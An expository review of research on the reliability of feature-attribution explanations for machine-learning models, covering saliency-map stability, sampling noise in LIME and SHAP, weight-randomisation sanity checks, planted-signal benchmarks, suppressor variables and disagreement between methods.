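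The maps look more alike than one would expect from the figure of 300. A thousand pixels are about 2% of a photograph of the usual size, and a neighbouring pixel can replace one of the top thousand without changing where the map is bright. Ghorbani and colleagues note in an appendix that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A person glancing at both versions of the heatmap would probably draw the same conclusion, but a program that used the exact list of top pixels would get a different result.

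Ghorbani and colleagues also explain why the maps change. To a first approximation, a small shift δ in the input changes the gradient by H·δ, where H is the matrix of the model's second derivatives. H is zero for a linear model, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but for a curved function with tens of thousands of inputs, many tiny shifts can add up to a large change in the gradient. Consistent with this, maps were steadier for another dataset with smaller images. They conclude that the methods aren't broken, because the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that sensitivity differs between them.

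For the rippled function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) from the previous section, the ratio above reaches 100,000, even though every gradient is correct. Someone debugging the function may need those gradients, but the slope without the ripples, which is 1, would be more useful to someone who wants to know how x generally affects the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar distinction. They accept explanations that include a model's erratic reliance on background noise when the goal is to trace an output back to its inputs, but they think explanations may need to be steadier than the model itself when the goal is to understand the phenomenon being modelled.

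SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast SmoothGrad's scores can change as the input changes, and the same limit for C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and it doesn't grow with the number of features. For the rippled function, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a score of practically 1 everywhere. However, this score describes the average slope in a neighbourhood around the input rather than the slope at the input itself.

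### Running the explainer again

LIME and SHAP draw random samples, and the choice of samples affects their attributions most when there are few. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records whether police rearrested them within two years. For one defendant, LIME gave contradictory scores with 100 samples and with 2,000.

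Slack and colleagues' remedy is to attach a margin of error to each score. They fit the linear regression behind LIME and SHAP by Bayesian methods, which give a probability distribution for each coefficient. The centre of the distribution is the usual LIME or SHAP score, and its spread gives a 95% credible interval, the range in which the score probably lies.

Across 13 sets of test cases, intervals computed from 100 samples contained the score that 10,000 samples gave 91% to 97% of the time for LIME and 88% to 98% of the time for SHAP. The intervals are therefore roughly as wide as they should be. Halving their width takes about four times as many samples. The number of samples needed also depends heavily on the input, so a default that is ample for one image can be far too low for another. For images of the digit 4, the loosest precision setting tested took 200 to 5,000 samples, and stricter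 settings took up to 20,000.

An explanation can have a narrow interval and still be inaccurate, because the "true" score in these tests is the one that the linear regression would give with unlimited samples, and the model may not be close to linear. For example, the function x₁ + x₁·x₂² from the first section is not linear. At the input (2, 3), with zeros for absent features, a linear fit that weights all four combinations equally gives 11 to x₁ and 9 to x₂, with a constant of −4.5.

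| Features present | Output | Linear fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 6.5 | −4.5 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Both | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 |

More samples would shrink the intervals around 11 and 9 toward zero but leave every error at 4.5. Readers need both the error and the uncertainty of the scores, which Slack and colleagues report separately. They also prove that with unlimited samples the error converges to the mismatch between the model and its linear approximation.

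In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) tested how much of a feature ranking stays the same across repeated runs. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, giving every feature 50 scores for each input. They then measured how separate the score distributions of different features were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart.

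For two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose averages differ by Δ, the distance is

d = 2 − 1/Φ(Δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A distance of 0.9 therefore requires a gap of about 2.7σ. If the two scores vary independently, a single run will then put them in the wrong order about 3% of the time.

When the model was a random forest, SHAP's rankings were at least as stable as LIME's for every input in two of the datasets, for 96% of inputs in the third and for 74% in the fourth. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, was often no better than a control that assigns random scores. On data about which customers leave a company, the control did at least as well as DiCE for 96% of inputs.

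SHAP's lead is partly due to the amount of computation it used. On two of the datasets its scores were practically identical in all 50 runs, which Conti and colleagues put down to the large sample size. One run is therefore enough in those cases, but the stability doesn't show that the scores are right. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful method would get the highest possible stability if it gave each feature the same arbitrary score in every run, with no two features scoring alike.

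A low k can also mislead, because a faithful explainer gets one when several features matter about equally. In tests with synthetic data, k fell as Conti and colleagues moved the true coefficients closer together. In such cases, a low k is best read as a tie, much like the ties Caraker and colleagues recommend for correlated features. Groups of features can be more reliable than exact ranks. With LIME on the customer data, the top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but the top four were for only about 30%.

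The distance itself is flawed because it grows with differences in spread as well as in average. Two features with equal average scores can be more than 0.9 apart if one varies about twelve times as much as the other, and k then counts them as safely ordered even though neither outranks the other.

### Replacing the model's weights

An explainer can also be stable because it hardly uses the model. An edge detector, which outlines sharp transitions in an image, produces pictures that look a lot like heatmaps without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

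1. Compute the heatmap for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each heatmap with the original.

In a second test they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training examples. Such a network can only have memorised the labels. If a network trained on the correct labels produces similar heatmaps, those heatmaps can't be showing what it learned about the relationship between images and labels.

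The methods they tested included guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back, which gives crisp pictures. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies the two maps together.

| Method | Heatmap after randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
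| GradCAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | Hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change almost at once, outline of the object remains |

The result in the last row is mixed because both methods multiply something by the input. The black background of a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the weights are, and the bright strokes usually don't, so the digit shows up even if the weights are random. Whether integrated gradients passes depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. The ranking of pixels without signs stays similar to the original even after many layers are randomized, but the correlation with signs drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. Many heatmaps show only the size of the scores, so a viewer could easily mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

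Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may be due to the images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may well respond to it too, so a good explainer could return similar maps for both. Photographs with a single centred object raise the same problem.

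They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would respond to. In one task, they pasted two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to label the pair by the espresso. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso. For a random network and for one without this fine-tuning, both methods highlighted both photographs. In another task, they added shapes to the digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both methods highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

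This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. It matters less to someone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues' finding still holds. There, the maps look almost the same for a trained network as for a random one, so they are unlikely to reveal a badly trained one. Yona and Greenfeld don't recommend guided backpropagation either. They conclude that the test, even when done carefully, is too weak a basis for choosing between methods that pass it.

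Researchers sometimes conclude too much from the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier designed to produce its own heatmaps, finds that the maps change a lot when the model's weights are randomized. The paper says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test only shows that the maps depend on the weights. Random scores would also pass, because two sets of them are uncorrelated. Even a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator, and returned the same random scores for every input, would pass the test while being perfectly stable across inputs and runs.

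### An index of several kinds of change

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several stability tests in an Explanation Reliability Index. For each test they measure the drift Δ, the average distance between the scores before and after a change, and convert it to 1/(1 + Δ). An index of 1 means that nothing moved. Their main experiments cover four kinds of change:

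- random noise in the input
- a feature that becomes a near-copy of another, where merging the two should not disturb the scores
- the step from one moment to the next in a time series
- the step from one saved version of the model to the next during training. (Separately retrained models can differ much more, as with the two thermometers.)

Drifts were measured for a network that forecasts electricity demand in Norway. One of the methods, permutation importance, scores a feature by shuffling its values. The random control assigns arbitrary scores.

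| Method | Noise | Near-copy | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.931 |
| SHAP | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.875 | 0.559 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.948 | 0.925 |
| Permutation importance | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.937 | 0.930 |
| Random control | 6.356 | 5.649 | 0.006 | 0.444 |

In the first two columns, the random control drifts about six times as much as the real methods, as one would hope, and more than thirty times as much on a dataset of movements recorded by smartphones. In the time column, the control drifts less than all four real methods, and the same is true on the other two datasets, including one of brain activity recordings. This is very odd, because scores drawn afresh at each moment should change constantly. Either the control kept its scores from one moment to the next, or the column doesn't measure what it is defined to measure.

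Other entries call for caution too. SHAP's drift during training on the movement data is listed as −0.29, but a distance cannot be negative. MCIR, the same group's method, conditions each feature on those correlated with it and has the best result, with zero drift on every test. These zeros hold "by construction" and are not measurements. The comparison also includes two statistical measures of dependence, but their entries are dependence scores, not drifts. The contrast between random and real methods under noise seems trustworthy, but a ranking of the real methods from these numbers does not, especially since three of the four are almost tied under noise on every dataset.

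In a smaller but more informative experiment in the same paper, Sengupta and colleagues trained a linear model on the features that an explainer ranked highest. They compared the linear model's R² (the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for) with the explainer's index for stability over time.

| Explainer | Stability index | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant scores for every input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
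| Average attribution | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Scores based on the label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Here the least stable explainer is the most useful and the most stable ones are the least useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability, in their sense of stability, is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The table supports "not sufficient" but contradicts "necessary", because gradient times input has the lowest index and the highest R². Three of the four explainers are artificial, so the reversal doesn't establish a general rule. When the same researchers compared established methods, the more stable ones were also more useful, with integrated gradients at the top (R² of 0.72) and random scores at the bottom (0.10).

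### Whether instability is built in

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that instability comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one, so it can't be corrected by fixing particular methods. Leonelli gives this as one reason to build AI systems around Bayesian networks, whose assumptions are explicit before any inference. For evidence of instability, Leonelli cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and reports no new measurements.

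For a curved function, part of the claim follows from geometry. The slope of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 2.2 at x = 1.1, so any explanation that reports the local slope has to change between the two. This change is information about the function, and an explainer that hid it would be worse. Sampling noise carries no information about the model, and taking more samples reduces it. If the function has ripples, averaging over a neighbourhood can also make the scores more stable, but no score can stay constant while reporting the exact slope at every point.

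Some stability measures can penalise an explainer for correctly showing that a model relies on different features for different inputs. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, compute SHAP scores for texts such as film reviews and average the similarity of the scores over all pairs with the same label. But two favourable reviews can praise a film in entirely different words, and a sensible classifier should then rely on different words. They acknowledge that their measure also picks up noise from SHAP itself. A low value may therefore come from the explainer, an erratic model or the variety of the texts, and readers can't tell which from the value alone.

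Leonelli's practical worry still holds despite these objections. If a benefits office refuses two nearly identical applicants and gives them different reasons, it should have to account for the difference, even if each reason correctly describes how the model treated that applicant. The remedy depends on the cause. The office can first rerun the explainer on each applicant with many more samples. If the reasons now agree, the difference was noise. If they still differ, the office can vary each applicant's income and see how the model's output changes. If the output changes similarly for both, the explainer caused the difference and a smoother one would help. If it doesn't, the model treats similar people differently, and a smoother explainer would only hide that.

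## Experiments in which the right attribution is known

Running an explainer repeatedly can show that its scores change, but not whether they are right. Testing whether they are right requires a model that is known to rely on particular features. Researchers usually get one by planting a signal, such as a watermark, in the training data, and then check whether the attributions highlight it. The main difficulty is making sure that the model uses the signal.

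### Forcing a model to use a watermark

An early benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), pasted objects such as dogs onto pictures of scenes. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. The object network was right 93.1% of the time when the scene was removed, but only 9.7% of the time, about chance, when only the scene was left. A good attribution should therefore score the dog higher for the object network than for the scene network. This right answer is only relative, because nobody knows how high either score should be.

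Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, warn against assuming that a network relies on a feature just because that feature predicts the label. If dogs always appear on one background and birds on another, a network can classify the images by the animal or by the background. They trained a network on a published dataset of this kind and found that it was accurate with either the animal or the background alone, so there was no basis for claiming that a correct heatmap must highlight the background.

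They addressed this by first making the original content useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned each photograph a new label by coin toss. Then they altered every photograph with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark. Only the watermark now predicts the label, so a network that is right far more than half the time must be using it. More generally, if each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, no model can expect an accuracy above the larger of r and 1 − r without using the watermark.

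A network can also base a negative answer on the absence of a watermark. The attribution should then highlight the empty spot where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count any score in that region as correct, whether or not the watermark is there. They measure the region's share of the sum of absolute scores, which should be close to 100%.

Researchers trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration (watermark, blur, brightness, hue and pixel noise), then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the picture, compared with 40% for random scores. Heatmaps often located a watermark better than the lack of one.

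A target of 100% is somewhat harsh, because a network can react slightly to the bird without changing its answer, and many small, correct scores outside the region can add up. But this doesn't explain why the region's share grew clearly during training only for SHAP with watermarks. The share should grow as a network's accuracy rises, because the network must be relying more on the planted signal.

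Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, the classifier could only reach its accuracy of more than 97% by using the articles. They then examined its attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each position in the text and are often read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, on average over 11 training runs. One likely reason for the low share is that this model mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect the "the" in front of it.

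### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In practice, people want attributions to reveal shortcuts they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to estimate the patient's age group, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images of the pre-puberty group. They added a striped pattern and a blurred background in the same way.

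To test whether a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other groups. If the network then classified more than 85% of these images as pre-puberty, it counted as relying on the tag. A network counted as normal if adding each planted signal changed the classification of fewer than 10% of images to the group associated with that signal.

They compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a visual similarity index where 1 means identical. The similarity should be high for a network that relies on the tag but low for a normal network, even when the picture contains the tag.

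| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. For the dog photographs, the gradient's heatmap resembles the ideal one more closely for the normal network than for the network that uses the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. For the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

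Users who don't suspect a tag may only look at heatmaps for images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps don't reveal the problem, and the people in their user study didn't reliably reject the faulty networks either. This arguably isn't a flaw in the attribution, because a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Their figures are also less clear than the conclusion. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of clean hand X-rays differed a good deal between the faulty and the normal network (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39), but a user who has only one network can't make this comparison.

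Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity index itself. In their test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, close to a perfect explainer's 1.000, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost zero for two random images. The index probably depends heavily on how the heatmaps are scaled, so its values mean little without a random control.

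Cardozo and colleagues propose using a second classifier to analyze heatmaps. They trained 100 networks that relied on a planted mark and 100 that didn't, all on simple pictures of shapes, and made heatmaps for them with integrated gradients. They then trained the classifier on the heatmaps of 140 networks to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the other 60. Compared with 50% for guessing, its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset, depending on the mark, and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second dataset, it was almost as accurate with unmarked pictures of shapes unrelated to the mark, although those heatmaps showed nothing a person would notice.

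So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut even when people can't see it in them. However, the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same mark, so whoever trained it already knew about the shortcut. The result also doesn't show that the scores were right, because any regular side effect of training on marked pictures would let the classifier succeed, even if the heatmaps highlighted the wrong pixels.

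### Whether explainers reason back from the output

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, suspect that explainers sometimes work backwards, favouring features that go with the output over features that produced it. They call this explanatory inversion. To test for it, they train a model normally and then add a misleading feature to the test data only:

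- In tables, they replace an irrelevant column with a noisy copy of the target.
- In pictures of circles and squares, they add a bright pixel to the corner of every square.
- In sentences that the model classifies by whether they contain "apple" or "banana", they usually add a word such as "peach" to the positive ones.

Since the model never learned to use the new feature, they argue, any score it receives must come from its correlation with the output.

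The inversion score combines two quantities, F and R. F measures how well the attributions match the effect of altering each feature. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution score and changes in the output when that feature is perturbed. The inversion score is √((R² + (1 − F)²)/2), where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Adding the misleading feature raised the score in every setting. For SHAP on TinyBERT, a small language model, it rose from 60.9% to 70.8%, but for LIME on the same model it rose only from 58.0% to 58.5%.

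Penalising R is strange because a correct explanation can get the worst possible value. For the model f(x) = 2x with a baseline of 0, the correct score is 2x. If x rises by 0.5, the output and the score both rise by 1, so they are perfectly correlated and R is at its worst. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues instead subtract the correlation from 1, which reverses the meaning of R, so it isn't clear what the reported values measure.

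The experiment also depends on the model ignoring the new feature, and one of the paper's results suggests that it didn't. Occlusion scores a feature by blanking it out and recording how much the output falls. If a model ignores a feature, adding it can't change any occlusion score. Yet for a neural network on tabular data, the agreement between occlusion scores and the right answer fell from 91.3% to 86.5% after the feature was added. Unless the two test sets differed in some other way, the network was responding to the added feature, which should therefore have received a nonzero score. Similarly, a language model that detects "apple" and "banana" might well react a little to "peach". Running the model with and without the word would show whether it does.

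Tan and colleagues also propose a correction that shrinks the scores that fluctuate most under small changes to the features. On average, it reduced the effect of the misleading feature on the inversion score by 1.8 percentage points. Given the doubts about that score, neither this improvement nor the original finding is good evidence that explainers reason backwards.

### A feature that only cancels noise

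In all these tests, a feature that the model uses belongs in the explanation. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, dispute this. Suppose a model has to predict a signal z, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two measurements:

x₁ = z + η
x₂ = η

Here η is noise independent of z, so x₂ alone contains no information about the target. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so the best linear model gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right answer 69% of the time, while x₁ and x₂ together always give it. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

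For z = 1 and η = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients (baseline 0), interventional SHAP | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 |

The second row is each feature's weight times its value. Conditional SHAP uses the expected output given each set of measurements. This is 0 with neither, 0 with x₂ alone, 0.76 with x₁ alone (a reading of 4 makes z = 1 likely but not certain), and 1 with both. So x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, an average of 0.12. The last row is the linear activation pattern, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It measures how strongly each feature varies with the model's output across the data. The output here is z, and x₂ is independent of z, so x₂ scores zero.

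Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a slightly more general version of this problem. The gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. (Their formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the conclusion holds.) Looking only at the top-ranked feature doesn't help, because the suppressor can rank first. If x₂ recorded half the noise, its weight would be −2, twice the size of x₁'s.

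The 2021 paper tested the same problem on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal affected the upper left and lower left corners, and a noise pattern affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right contained no information about the class, but a linear classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. Each method's score was the chance that it ranks a pixel related to the class above one that isn't, so guessing would score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect, while the activation pattern came close to 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the noise-only corner more importance than the signal-only corner.

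### What "important" means for a suppressor

The model does use x₂, however. If x₂ rises by 1, the output falls by 1, and if the sensor for x₂ breaks, the predictions go wrong. An attribution of zero would hide this from an engineer. Wilming and colleagues don't deny that the model uses x₂, but they distinguish features that influence the model from features that are statistically related to the target. They argue that only the second kind should count as important, because people usually understand the word that way.

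Their medical example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. But a score of zero would suggest that the entry for sex doesn't matter, when an incorrect entry could cause the model to give the wrong diagnosis. The clinician needs to know both that the model uses sex and that sex alone doesn't predict the disease, and a single score can't convey both.

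The dispute is therefore about which question attributions should answer, not whether anyone has calculated wrongly, much as with the meanings of "important" that Bordt and colleagues distinguish. Wilming and colleagues' tests show that ordinary attributions are a poor guide to which features are related to the target, but not that they misdescribe the model. The methods that did best in the image test have the opposite weakness. Two of them, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced heatmaps for individual images that barely resembled those images, which suggests that the heatmaps mostly described the dataset as a whole.

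*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method meant to remove suppressors from explanations of single predictions. PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model near the input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across real training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.

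In their example, there are two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a noise term d. The model sees

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and has to decide whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. It can do so by calculating (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁·s₂. Take s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, so the input is (3, 0, 1). The slopes there are 1, 2 and 1, so LIME would give the suppressor x₃ about as much weight as x₁. But the linear approximation is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ up to a constant, and substituting the definitions gives s₁ + 2s₂. The noise has cancelled out, so x₃ doesn't vary with it and gets a score of zero.

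This calculation uses correlations across the whole dataset. Among examples very close to the input, the three features are practically uncorrelated, and the scores return to the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. Gjølbye and colleagues are therefore wrong to state the result for any weighting that depends only on the distance from the input. The result holds only if the neighbourhood is wide enough for the noise to show up in several features at once, which limits how local the explanation can be.

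PatternLocal usually beat the other methods on the non-linear tasks in *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of images in which the class depends on block shapes hidden in noise. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated between pixels, two simple edge detectors that don't use the model did as well as PatternLocal or better. A method can evidently do well on this benchmark by finding shapes in the picture instead of explaining the classifier.

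Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings by comparing its heatmaps with the right answer on a separate set of images. This makes the comparison fair, but such tuning is impossible for a real model because the right answer is unknown. PatternLocal also needs training data close to the input and works best when the images are aligned, which is usual for brain scans but not for everyday photographs.

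### From planted signals to real models

*AttributionLab* (2023), a benchmark with entirely synthetic settings, acknowledges that they may look primitive next to real data and networks, but presents them as a laboratory for examining methods before anyone relies on them. Failure in this laboratory disproves the claim that a method works in general, while success is weaker evidence that it works on other models. A planted watermark is a single strong signal in a known place, whereas a real model may combine thousands of weak ones.

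Results don't carry over well even from one planted signal to another. SHAP tracked a network's growing reliance on a watermark but not on the other alterations, and attributions that detected a hospital tag missed a blurred background. In a similar experiment on text, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that the best method depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

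Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train similar models that are certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. This makes the test more like the real case, since the data and the type of network stay the same. It works best when the developers have a particular fault in mind, such as reliance on hospital tags, and can plant one like it.

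Large language models are harder to test this way. Tan and colleagues used a two-layer version of TinyBERT, and its task was to spot two words. A developer could fine-tune a much larger model to rely on a planted phrase and check whether an attribution finds it, but this would test the attribution only on behavior the developer had just added. Most of what such a model does comes from its earlier training on vast amounts of text, and nobody knows the right attributions for that behavior.

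## Disagreement between methods and between equally accurate models

When nobody knows the right attribution, people can still run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

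All but one of them thought scores from different methods can't be compared directly, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up a probability. But they expected the methods to pick the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

### How much methods disagree

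Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan refusal. One ranks the features income, debt, age, and the other ranks them income, age, debt. Income and debt each have the same sign in both explanations, but age has opposite signs.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that are on both lists | 3/3 |
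| Rank agreement | Share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 2/3 |

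"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS) and loan applicants, and on news texts and photographs. It used enough samples for the scores to settle, and it calculated exact Shapley values for COMPAS, which has only seven features. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but the data have only seven features, so the top fives of two random rankings would overlap by 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, which have 20 features, and stronger still for the news texts, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

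For photographs, LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of each picture, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units affects agreement, but the two comparisons also used different methods, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of method.

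### How people choose between explanations

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners each looked at five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. Krishna and colleagues had selected the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so the results indicate how people resolve disagreements but not how common disagreements are.

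About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons is evidence about which explanation describes the model better. Intuition is an especially poor guide when the model is faulty, as the newsgroup classifier was.

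Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had no principled approach, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### A case from cancer pathology

Methods can also overlap fairly well. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compares GradCAM, its refinement GradCAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME on three networks that look for breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. The study reduced each heatmap to a highlighted region, then divided twice the area shared by two regions by the sum of their areas. This measure, the Dice coefficient, is 0 for no overlap and 1 for identical regions. The averages for pairs of methods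 ranged from 0.52 to 0.71.

Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) therefore overstates the disagreement when it says that the tools "cannot agree on what matters most". However, the overlap is hard to judge without a random control, because two random maps that each highlight half the picture would score about 0.5.

The methods differed more clearly in their strengths. GradCAM++ best matched the areas pathologists had marked as cancerous, and SHAP did best when Costa da Silva removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the prediction fell. The paper describes GradCAM++'s lead over SHAP in matching the pathologists' markings as not statistically significant, although the confidence intervals it reports for the two averages are far apart.

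Costa da Silva argues that when methods with different foundations highlight the same area, it probably matters to the network, and suggests showing pathologists the areas that at least two methods highlight. Such agreement is some evidence, but the methods could all tend to highlight conspicuous cells, much as several heatmaps outlined the object in untrained networks. Costa da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and how well its heatmaps match the pathologists, and takes this as a sign that the networks use medically relevant features. However, the correlation calculated from the paper's published averages is only about 0.5, and those averages come from just three networks.

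### Whether the methods answer different questions

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) acknowledge an objection to all these comparisons. If each method measures a different aspect of the model, there is no reason to expect the methods to agree.

Krishna and colleagues' results partly support this. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. For logistic regression, this pattern follows from the mathematics. The model passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, so the gradient and SmoothGrad's average of nearby gradients are both proportional to the weights. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros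 are both proportional to each feature's weight times its value.

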